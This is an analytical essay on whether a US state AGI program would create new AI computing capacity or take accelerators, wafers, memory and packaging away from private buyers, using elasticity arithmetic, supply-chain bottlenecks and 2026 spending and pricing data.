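# Would a state AGI program add computing power or take it from private companies?

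## What a state AGI program would buy, and what counts as adding compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. The organizations trying hardest to build one are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compete for compute, the field's term for chips built for AI work (accelerators), the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. Since 2024 a congressional commission and several writers have argued that the United States government should fund its own effort. A state AGI program here means any government-funded effort to train frontier AI systems, whether the government buys its compute, builds it or takes it over from companies.

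Such a program would arrive late in a market where the big buyers have contracted for supply years ahead. If the government orders a million accelerators and factories make a million more than they otherwise would have, the world has more compute. If the factories are already at full capacity, the government's million come out of other customers' orders, and the public has paid, probably at a higher price, only to change who owns the chips. The government may want that change, since an official who thinks AGI is too dangerous for private hands will prefer a public cluster to a corporate one of equal size. But wanting public control doesn't support the claim that a program would speed up AI by adding hardware.

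The best-known public estimate leaves open whether a state program would add computing power or take it from private companies. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that a national project could train a model with thousands of times the compute used for GPT-4. The difficulties they acknowledge leaving out include "substantial price effects from increased compute demand."

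### From wafer to working data center

An accelerator starts as a logic wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimeters across on which a chip factory, or fab, builds processor circuits over several months. The Taiwanese company TSMC does this for nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly with a generation of its technology called N3, or 3-nanometer. One wafer yields at most a few dozen of the very large processors AI requires.

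The processor needs fast memory beside it, because training a model moves huge amounts of data in and out. Three companies make the right kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack memory chips and wire them together vertically. TSMC then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks close together on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The result is an accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU.

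Equipment makers put the accelerators into servers, along with ordinary processors, networking gear and cooling. The servers need a building with its own electrical and cooling plant, and the building needs a grid connection or its own power station. All of this must be in place before the accelerators can be used for training.

The inputs in this chain can't replace one another, so the scarcest one at any time, the binding input, limits how many accelerators can go into service. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's supply of wafers is enough for 12 million accelerators, memory for 10 million, and finished and powered data centers for 9 million. Then 9 million go into service. A government that pays for more wafers adds nothing that year. If it pays for more powered data centers, each additional accelerator they can house adds one to the total, until memory becomes the limit at 10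 million.

### The proposals, and where things stand

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a state AGI program its top recommendation. In the sentence Berg and Ho quote, the commission asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, but did not say what the program should buy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further five months earlier in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane course. The trillions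 might pay for chips and power that nobody would otherwise have produced, whereas merging the labs to "use every GPU we can find" would pool machines that already exist. Berg and Ho's definition of a national project also includes both new spending, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and the consolidation of private compute.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), who run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on the national security risks of AI, call for a new, secure, gigawatt-scale data center because they believe Chinese intelligence has penetrated the existing laboratories. But a new building would not by itself add chips. They note that AI chip fabrication and packaging happen largely in Taiwan and that moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Until then, the secure site would use accelerators from the same production lines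 that supply everyone else.

As of the start of December 2026, neither the White House nor Congress appears to have announced or funded a state AGI program. The closest thing to one is the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025. In *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House describes it as an effort to apply AI to science, in which 15 federal agencies work with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. It is not a project to train a frontier model. In July, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 of its projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

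On October 8 eleven companies pledged a further $2.4 billion to Genesis, all of it in computing credits and software tools rather than cash, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The White House has not said over what period the companies will provide the credits or how they valued them. The government did not order the companies to contribute, but unless a company builds extra capacity to honor its pledge, the computing hours it gives federal scientists will be unavailable to other customers. The same goes for National Compute, a new private company that plans to collect 2 gigawatts of capacity from existing cloud providers by 2030 and rent it to researchers, businesses and agencies. So far 750 megawatts have been allocated, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă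 donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which cites Politico.

The November elections do not seem to have brought a state program closer. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and data centers, with the shape of any legislation still unclear. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on data centers, model safety and workers' welfare, and possibly, before the new Congress sits, limits on chip exports. The firm also reports that voters restricted data centers through more than 40 ballot measures. A state program that wanted to build at gigawatt scale would have to deal with this opposition.

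### How much money, against how much

Advocates cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, and Berg and Ho convert both into current terms by applying each program's peak share of US economic output to today's economy. The table compares their figures with the 2026 capital spending plans that the four biggest American data center builders gave with their third-quarter results, as compiled by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

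| Spending in one year | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, 0.4% of GDP | about $122 billion |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, 0.8% of GDP | about $244 billion |
| Amazon, 2026 | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google), 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion |
| The four companies together, 2026 | $720–740 billion |

A Manhattan-sized year comes to about a sixth of what the four companies plan to spend, and an Apollo-sized year to about a third. The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, a rate that would cover a Manhattan-sized year in under eight weeks. The comparison is loose because Amazon's figure includes its warehouses (its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the quarter), Meta has no public cloud business, and all four also build abroad.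 Still, the proportions have changed since July 2025, when Berg and Ho found that Apollo-scale spending roughly matched the $230 billion a year they projected for AI hardware in the United States on existing trends. A government that spent as much today would be one of several large customers.

A state program would also be a late buyer. Alphabet disclosed $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that have yet to start and other obligations. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that having the money was not enough to get data centers on schedule.

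But there is also evidence that private demand could weaken. The same four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), a Reuters analysis carried by Financial Express, finds that this had not happened since 2011. Meta (2026) launched about $35 billion of share offerings in October to help pay for its plans. If investors lose patience and companies begin to cancel orders, a state order could keep otherwise idle production lines busy, and would then add much more computing power than it would when every line is full.

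### Added share and displaced share

The added share of a state order is the part that producers match with output they would not otherwise have made. The displaced share is the rest, which other buyers give up. If the government orders one million accelerators and the industry makes 300,000 more than it otherwise would have, the added share is 30% and the displaced share is 70%.

Both figures depend on what would have happened if the government had not placed the order. New accelerators delivered to a government site are displaced supply if Nvidia would otherwise have sold them to Microsoft, and a new fab adds nothing if TSMC would have built it anyway. An order might take nearly all its compute from other buyers in the first year but add a great deal by the fourth, once production lines it helped finance start up, so any estimate of the added share needs to specify a year. Some displaced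 buyers also wait instead of cancelling, and a company that gets its accelerators a year late loses a year of their use even if it ends up with the same number.

TSMC's N3 lines also make processors for phones and laptops. If a phone maker gives up wafers and TSMC turns them into accelerators, the world has more compute and fewer phones, even though TSMC has processed no more wafers. World compute therefore rises by the added share plus the part of the displaced share that comes from buyers outside AI.

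### Three totals

People who say that a state program would "increase compute" may mean compute worldwide, compute located in the United States, or compute available to the largest single project. These can change independently. Suppose that in one year the industry makes 10 million accelerators, with 7 million going to sites in the United States and 3 million to sites abroad. The largest private project has 600,000. The government then orders one million for a single domestic project, and any it takes from other buyers come from American and foreign buyers in proportion to their shares.

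| Case (millions of accelerators) | World | United States | Largest single project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No state program | 10.0 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| State order, factories cannot expand | 10.0 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| State order, factories make 400,000 more | 10.4 | 7.58 | 1.0 |
| No order; two companies pool 600,000 and 400,000 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

When the factories cannot expand, the order enlarges the largest project by two-thirds but does not change total world compute. The United States gains 300,000 accelerators that would have gone to buyers abroad, while American companies lose 700,000. Pooling adds the same million accelerators to the largest project without any new chips being bought. The largest project is the same size in the last three rows, so its size alone does not distinguish these cases.

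Which total matters depends on the purpose. For a government that wants to train a bigger model than any rival, it is the largest project's compute, and by that measure Aschenbrenner's merger makes sense even if it adds no chips. For someone who wants American companies, universities and hospitals to have more AI capacity, the second row is close to a loss, because the state's gain of a million has to be set against what the private sector gave up. World compute shows whether the money led to any new capacity.

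### The example order

The calculations all assume that a state program orders one million Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's 2026 generation of accelerators. One GPU here means one complete package, with two large processor chips and eight stacks of HBM.

Nvidia does not publish list prices for its data center accelerators, but Berg and Ho's figure for computing speed per dollar implies about $45,000 for an H100, the Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022. At that price, a million accelerators would cost $45 billion. Rubin is two generations newer and has far more silicon and memory, so the true cost is probably well above that. Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure was about 65% servers and networking and 35% data centers. Applying that split to the $45 billion brings the total to about $70 billion. That is more than half of one year's spending on a Manhattan-sized program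 and nearly a tenth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

The example order would also need a great deal of electricity. At the power draw that Berg and Ho use for H100 servers, plus their 10% allowance for cooling and other overhead, a million accelerators take about 1.4 gigawatts at full load, a quarter of New York City's average consumption. Rubin draws more per unit, so the order would need at least as much power as the gigawatt-scale site that Harris and Harris propose. The uncertainty about price has little effect on the split between added and displaced compute, which depends mainly on how many units the state wants compared with how many the industry can make and power. A higher price per GPU would cost taxpayers more but wouldn't change that comparison.

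## How a state order splits between new output and displaced buyers

A large new order raises the market price. Suppliers then make units that were not worth making at the old price, and existing buyers give up purchases that are no longer worth the money. Every unit the state receives comes from one of these two responses, so the share that is new output depends on their relative size.

Economists measure each response with an elasticity. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises 1%. Demand elasticity here is the percentage by which all other buyers together cut their purchases when the price rises 1%.

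### The formula

A market clears by price when the price moves until buyers want exactly as much as suppliers make. Let s be the supply elasticity, d the demand elasticity, and g the state order as a fraction of the market before the order arrives. The order raises the price by some fraction p. Suppliers raise output by s × p, and the other buyers cut their purchases by d × p. The price stops rising when the extra output and the forgone purchases together cover the order:

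s × p + d × p = g

Dividing both sides by s + d gives the price rise:

p = g ÷ (s + d)

The added share is the extra output, s × p, as a fraction of the order, g. Replacing p with the expression above makes g cancel out:

added share = s ÷ (s + d)

The displaced share is the remainder, d ÷ (s + d). The order size g cancels out, so doubling the order doubles the price increase but leaves the added share the same. This holds only while the order is too small to change the elasticities. An order large enough to push factories against their physical limits would lower the supply elasticity s, and therefore the added share.

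The example order of one million accelerators is 10% of a market of 10 million a year, the hypothetical size used earlier. The elasticities in the table are also illustrative. A supply elasticity of 0.1 represents an industry whose factories are nearly full, and 2 represents one with several years to build new factories.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price rise | Newly made | Given up by other buyers |
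| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 167,000 | 833,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6% | 62,500 | 937,500 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3% | 571,000 | 429,000 |

In the first row the price has to rise by 10% ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. That gets suppliers to make 1.7% more, which is 167,000 accelerators, and makes other buyers give up 8.3% of what they had planned to buy. The added share is about 17%. In the second row a 4% rise is enough, because suppliers respond twenty times as strongly, and the added share is 80%. (A 17% price rise stretches a formula meant for small changes. If the elasticities stay constant over the whole range, the rise in the first row is nearer 19%, but the added share hardly moves.)

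The last two rows assume that other buyers react more strongly to price. Prices rise less than in the matching rows above, but the state displaces more accelerators because other buyers cut back at smaller price increases. So even if prices barely moved after a state order, the order might have added little new output.

In the low-elasticity case, the order raises the price from the assumed $45,000 per accelerator, and the state pays $52.5 billion in total. The world ends up with 167,000 more accelerators than it would otherwise have had, so the state spends about $315,000 for each one added, compared with roughly $58,500 in the second row. The other buyers spend 7% more in total and receive 8% fewer accelerators.

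### A fixed budget instead of a fixed quantity

The analysis so far assumes that the state buys a million units at any price, but Congress appropriates dollars. If the program's budget is capped at $45 billion, the state buys fewer units as the price rises, so the price rises less than it would with a fixed order of a million units.

With the elasticities in the first row, the price rises about 14.5% and the money buys 873,000 accelerators. About 145,000 of these are new output, and the other 727,000 or so would have gone to other buyers. With the elasticities in the second row, the state gets 963,000, of which 770,000 are new. The new shares are still 17% and 80%, because the formula contains only the two elasticities. But the state now bears part of the shortage, because its money buys fewer accelerators at the higher price.

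In the extreme case, output cannot grow and every buyer has a fixed budget. If private companies spend $450 billion and the state spends $45 billion in a market with 10 million accelerators, the state's order raises the price 10%, from $45,000 to $49,500. The state gets 909,000 accelerators, all of which private companies would otherwise have bought.

Whether a real program would behave like a fixed budget depends on its purpose. If its managers need a cluster of a certain size for one large training run, 87% of that cluster may be of little use to them, and they will probably go back to Congress for the money to buy the rest. The order then acts like a fixed quantity again.

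### How buyers reacted when prices rose

Evidence on the true elasticities is rough. The best-documented case is DRAM, the ordinary memory used in phones, computers and servers, which HBM makers produce in the same factories as HBM. According to I-Connect007's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018), the price per unit of memory was 47% higher in January 2018 than a year earlier, while volume growth had halved, from 40% in 2016 to 20% in 2017. If volume would have grown 40% again at the old price, buyers took about 14% less memory than they would have, which implies a demand elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4. This estimate depends heavily on the 40% assumption, since nobody knows how fast demand would have grown. All three big producers told investors to expect about 20% growth again in 2018, so the 47% price rise had not led them to plan faster growth.

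Memory prices jumped again in 2026. *Demand Destruction*, from the newsletter techstock01, reports that memory rose from about 15% to about 35% of the cost of a smartphone's components, and that forecasts for the year's phone sales went from 2% growth to a 13% fall. If the other components' costs didn't change, the whole set became about 31% more expensive and the sales forecast fell by about 15%. That would put the elasticity near 0.5, measured against the cost of the phone's components. It is much lower measured against the price of memory, which roughly tripled on the same assumption, although phone makers also put less memory in each device.

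The companies that buy accelerators, by contrast, raised their budgets. In April 2026 Microsoft said it expected to spend roughly $190 billion on capital projects that calendar year, about $25 billion of it because of higher component prices. The same equipment would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, an increase of around 15%. The $25 billion is more than half the assumed cost of the example order, and it bought no additional hardware. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told an analyst that she had given the figure to help investors gauge volumes.

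Microsoft has since lowered its forecast to about $170 billion. CFO Dive attributes the first reduction, to $175 billion, to a change in how Microsoft accounts for data center leases, and the late deliveries by outside suppliers caused the second. Neither reduction came from Microsoft refusing to pay higher prices. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from the end of October, Hood still includes higher memory and storage costs in the company's spending and expects them to continue into 2027.

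In its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) also raised its spending forecast for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, mainly because it expected higher component prices and only "to a lesser extent" because of additional data center costs for future years.

When buyers respond to a higher price by spending more in total, their demand elasticity is below 1. It may be well below 1 for the companies that want accelerators most, though their behavior in 2026 doesn't measure it cleanly, because use of AI was growing at the same time and they would have wanted more hardware at any price. With a demand elasticity of 0.2 and a supply elasticity of 0.1, the share of the state's order met by new output doubles to 33%, because other buyers give up less hardware, but the price also rises by 33%.

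### The scarcest input sets the supply response

The scarcest of wafers, memory, packaging and powered data centers limits output, so the formula's single supply elasticity is the elasticity of that input. Spending more on the others adds no output until one of them becomes the bottleneck.

The main constraint on accelerator output has already changed more than once. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) list packaging and data center power among the earlier constraints and conclude that by March 2026 the limit was silicon, above all TSMC's N3 wafers. They also say that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, because extra packaging lines would have no processors to package. A state contract for more packaging might have added accelerators in the spring of 2024, but it would not have done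 so in the spring of 2026.

They also expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other fabs. Wafer supply can therefore respond to demand in the short run, but only slightly. A larger increase requires new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, and TSMC has to build those before it can install equipment. Memory makers face the same limit.

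When chip supply limits how much computing power can be built, filling a state data center with accelerators that private companies would otherwise have bought also means that some of the space and power those companies had prepared goes unused. A count of new state facilities would not include that loss.

Having a single binding input favors the expansion view in one respect, because that input accounts for only part of an accelerator's price. A modest percentage rise in the accelerator's price can therefore pay for a much larger one in the input's price. Suppose wafers make up 20% of the price and nothing else is scarce. If accelerator prices rise 17% and the wafer maker receives the whole increase, it can charge about 85% more per wafer. A wafer supply elasticity of 0.1 then implies an accelerator supply elasticity of 0.5 (0.1 divided by 0.2), which raises the share of the order met by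 new output in the first case from 17% to 50%.

How much new output a state order produces depends on whether the money reaches the fab. If Nvidia or another accelerator seller keeps the price increase as profit, the wafer maker has no new reason to expand. A new cleanroom also takes more than a year to build, whatever the wafer price. A state that wants more new output would do better to pay the owner of the bottleneck directly than to bid for finished accelerators and hope the higher price reaches that owner.

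### When suppliers ration

The analysis above assumes that a buyer who pays the market price gets the goods. In much of the accelerator supply chain, suppliers instead negotiate prices, keep them below what the most desperate customer would pay, and decide how much each customer gets.

Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among customers competing for N3 wafers. In 2026 TSMC gave makers of AI chips priority over makers of phones and PCs. They say it did so because AI customers order larger, more expensive chips and contribute to its growth, and because commitments from AI laboratories let it see demand several years ahead. They argue that for the next two years TSMC cannot add enough capacity to meet demand, so one customer can get more wafers only if another gives some up.

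Consider the same industry of 10 million accelerators, but at a negotiated price at which private buyers want 12 million. The state now asks for one million. What it receives depends entirely on its place in line:

- If suppliers serve existing customers first, the state gets nothing that year and displaces nobody.
- If they fill every order in the same proportion, the state gets about 770,000, all of which would have gone to others.
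- With priority, the state gets its full million and private buyers lose a million.

In each case, the added share is zero and the price does not change. The formula would have predicted a higher price and some new output, but here suppliers see no price rise to respond to. A longer queue can still lead them to expand, especially if the new customer commits to buying for years, but the extra output comes with the next round of factories.

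A government could obtain priority by law. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its contracts ahead of a company's other work, but most of TSMC's leading-edge production is in Taiwan. A government could also win priority by paying in advance. In *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*, Faisal (2026) relays Chinese press reports that TSMC has begun to set credit limits for its customers, demand cash for orders above the limit and ask some customers to prepay to hold their capacity. TSMC has not confirmed this. If the reports are true, a government that can pay years in advance would have an advantage over a heavily indebted chip designer, and some of the displaced buyers would be companies with weak balance sheets.

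Long-term agreements fix prices and quantities for part of the market, so any shock falls entirely on the rest. Suppose buyers have contracted for 8 million of the 10 million accelerators, leaving 2 million open to bids. With the first row's elasticities, a state order of one million raises the open-market price by 50% on the simple formula, and by nearly 70% if the elasticities stay constant over such a large jump. About half the order would then be new output, because contracted buyers no longer cut their purchases and suppliers respond to a much higher price. Buyers without contracts would lose about a quarter of their accelerators, or half if the fabs were full and could not raise output. These buyers are mostly the customers with the least market power, such as smaller companies and universities.

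### What happened to rental prices

The GPU rental market is the closest thing to that open part. Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, at rates that can change from week to week. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an analysis of these rates using figures from the data company Ornn Data. The cost of renting an H200, an Nvidia accelerator from 2024, had risen 160% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rates had risen 120% for the B200, from the following generation, and 35% for the older H100.

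A Russian account of the same analysis, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111% and 54%. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the analysis also compares actual rents with what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. In both accounts, rents for the H200 and B200 are more than double their January rates, at an age when rents would normally be falling.

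The increase was not steady. In the first quarter, rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level, and they began to recover only in April and May. The H200's rent jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and then rose again. By November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), a B200 rented for an implied $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 for $10.85, down 5.7% in a week.

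These numbers should be read with some caution. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that mid-October transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53, nearly 30% higher for the same chip. S&P Global Energy, which started publishing its own daily GPU price assessments in December, says rates vary with the chip's generation, the provider, the type of service and the contract, which makes comparable capacity hard to price.

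Even so, rents on existing accelerators rose in 2026 while producers shipped more new ones than ever before, so demand must have grown faster than supply. A program that rented to start quickly would have paid those higher rates and taken almost every hour from another customer, because the supply of H200s installed last year is fixed. In March, SemiAnalysis asked every smaller cloud provider it knew for a modest cluster and found that they had already committed all their capacity.

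### If private demand falls

When factories have idle lines, a state order can add output without displacing private buyers. Suppose private demand drops from 10 million accelerators to 8.5 million, and suppliers hold their price and cut production. A state order for one million then restarts idle lines and raises output to 9.5 million, so the added share is 100%. If only 300,000 units of capacity are idle, the first 300,000 accelerators are all new and the remaining 700,000 split according to the formula. With the first row's elasticities, the added share of the whole order is about 42%.

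Suppliers might instead cut prices until private buyers took the surplus. A state order would then displace buyers who would purchase only at the lower price, rather than companies with urgent plans.

The effect of a state order also depends on what caused the slack. In a funding squeeze, companies still want accelerators but cannot pay for them, so the order replaces purchases that lenders and shareholders have stopped financing. If companies have instead voluntarily slowed down, agreeing to train large models less often or at a smaller scale, a state order for training hardware would add compute and undo part of the slowdown. People who supported the slowdown for safety reasons would object to the order for that reason.

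By the start of December 2026 the big technology companies were showing signs of financial strain. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion left after capital spending over the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. When Meta raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion in October, its shares fell 6.1% in a day and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a new high, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026). A portfolio manager quoted there said investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex." An eToro analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because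 of funding costs or because laboratories were pacing their development.

Demand at chip factories had not yet fallen. TSMC's October revenue was 60% higher than a year earlier, faster growth than in the previous quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is TSM Stock Rising Overnight?*. On November 23 Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said that customers had not adjusted their orders. Many of Taiwan's exporters already had their orders for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Chip Executives Expect AI Demand to Hold Amid Nvidia Inquiry* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend more next year, and Microsoft said at the end of October that demand still exceeded what it could supply.

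The closest thing to a sign of spare capacity at TSMC is an unconfirmed November report that Nvidia might slow its orders, which appeared during an inquiry involving Nvidia's chief executive. The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026) describes investors who want proof that TSMC could replace any lost business, even as estimates of its 2027 earnings keep rising. But Eastmoney's *英伟达据悉有意放缓芯片订单* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, quotes people at custom AI chip designers who said their customers would take all the capacity TSMC could offer. If so, other buyers would be waiting for any wafers Nvidia gave up, and a state program that took them would be outbidding those buyers rather than using idle capacity.

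## Chips and memory: which buyers would give up supply

Which buyers would give up supply to a state order depends on who else uses the scarcest input. If that input is N3 wafers, phone and computer makers can be among those who lose supply. Almost nobody outside AI buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so when those are scarce, the state can get them only from other AI buyers or from new production lines. The scarcest input has changed since 2025, and so have the buyers most likely to lose supply.

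### What AI chips took in 2025

Epoch AI, the research group that published Berg and Ho's estimate, calculated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their accelerators in 2025. They used only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which are made on 3- to 5-nanometer processes.

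Companies don't publish these quantities, so Epoch estimated both the supply and the use of each input. For logic supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from the advanced processes by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up because TSMC has only about 90% of the market. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it assumed that TSMC's monthly capacity changed steadily between outside year-end estimates, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It put HBM supply at $31.6 billion, based on Micron's estimates of the size of the market.

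To estimate how much of the supply the four companies used, Epoch took its own estimates of how many of each chip they sold and added the stock that Nvidia and AMD were holding. It converted those units into wafers, packaging and memory using the size of each processor, the number of working processors per wafer and the gigabytes of HBM per chip. TSMC fabricates a processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, so Epoch compared the accelerators of 2025 with logic wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. It ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, such as wafer prices and defect rates, and reported the median.

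Epoch infers unit sales from revenue and relies partly on analysts and press reports for chip specifications. It also leaves out any stock at Google and Amazon, so it probably understates the AI share slightly. Errors like these could move a share by several percentage points but are unlikely to account for the gap between 12% and 90%.

Epoch reads the figures as a sign that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. The shares alone don't establish that, because AI companies are almost the only customers for HBM and CoWoS and would take most of the supply even in a glut. The shares are better evidence of whose supply a new AI buyer would take. In 2025, such a buyer could get HBM or packaging only from another AI buyer or from new production lines, while 88% of advanced wafers went into other products, largely phones and PCs.

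### Why the shortage moved to N3

That cushion shrank in 2026, when AI chips moved onto the process that phones were already using. TSMC made Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B200, on processes from its 5-nanometer family. Rubin uses N3. According to Chiam and colleagues, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's range moved to N3 at about the same time, and so did the processors and network switches that go into the same racks. They estimate that all this takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. Apple's chips and other phone and PC processors take most of the rest, and together these orders fill every line. (Epoch's 12% is not comparable, because it also counts 5-nanometer wafers.)

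TSMC had not built enough capacity for the AI boom, and its capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, more than two years after the boom began. According to the market research firm TrendForce, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says the company has historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. TSMC is now making an exception for its N3 process, but the first of the new fabs will not produce in volume until 2027.

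### Packaging is short too, but it expands faster

In March, Chiam and colleagues judged that packaging supply was still limited but that the shortage was easing. One reason is that outside companies such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and Amazon and Google have begun to use Intel's rival process, EMIB, for some of their chips.

Later reports on packaging supply are less encouraging. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the gap would narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of the year. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). In September, Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) still listed packaging among TSMC's shortages.

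On TSMC's October earnings call, its finance chief said the company would ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei said on the same call that demand still exceeded supply, even though TSMC was adding a great deal every year. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible price rise, which TSMC has not confirmed. If TSMC is considering a 20% increase, demand probably still exceeds supply.

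Even so, packaging capacity is projected to roughly triple in two years. Epoch's sources put TSMC at 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. Estimates for 2026 range from 106,000 (Tom's Hardware) to 140,000 (TrendForce). For 2027, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) relays a figure of 200,000, and Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000.

TSMC can expand packaging quickly because a new line depends mostly on getting the machines. Tom's Hardware reports that these now take up to eight months to arrive, while *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives at least seven to nine. Testing could slow the expansion, since a Rubin GPU may need up to seven times as long on the test equipment as a Hopper GPU. Still, if a state order took packaging from other buyers, the shortage would probably last about a year,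 while new wafer and memory plants take much longer to build.

### The example order in wafers

Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' share of TSMC's N3 capacity at 437,000 wafers in 2026. They calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of these, about 109,000, to AI, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. At that rate of 6.4 GPUs per wafer, the example order of one million GPUs would need about 156,000 wafers. Because 0.7 million is rounded from somewhere between 0.65 and 0.75 million, the order could need anywhere from about 146,000 to 168,000 wafers.

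The central figure for the example order is 36% of the 437,000 N3 wafers that phone makers use in a year. AI leaves about 40% of N3 output for phones and everything else, so TSMC must make more than a million N3 wafers a year. The example order is therefore at most about 15% of total N3 output.

The estimate of 6.4 GPUs per wafer looks low. Each Rubin GPU has two large processor chips, so 6.4 GPUs use about 13 working processors from a wafer with room for a few dozen. Defects explain some of the difference, and the figure may also cover the other N3 chips in a Rubin rack. If TSMC can get twice as many GPUs from each wafer, the order needs about 78,000 wafers.

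### Phones first, then other AI buyers

At 2026 output, phone and PC makers could give up enough wafers to fill the entire example order and still keep well over half of their supply. They could not keep that much in 2027, when Chiam and colleagues model AI as using 86% of N3 output, leaving 14% for everyone else. The example order would take somewhat less than 15% of the larger 2027 total. That is nearly everything left outside AI, or about half of it if the more generous conversion is right.

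Phone makers are retreating from N3 partly because they planned to move their best chips to N2, TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process. The shortage is speeding up that move. Companies that can't get enough N3 can keep selling older designs for longer or go straight to N2. TSMC expects to more than double N2 capacity in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). A phone maker that loses N3 wafers in 2027 may therefore still sell phones, possibly at higher prices.

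A government ordering in December 2026 would be too late to get most of the phone makers' wafers. Given the 16-week lag in Epoch's study, TSMC would already have started the processors for accelerators that ship in early 2027. The order would have to be filled from 2027 production, when hardly any non-AI wafers will be left.

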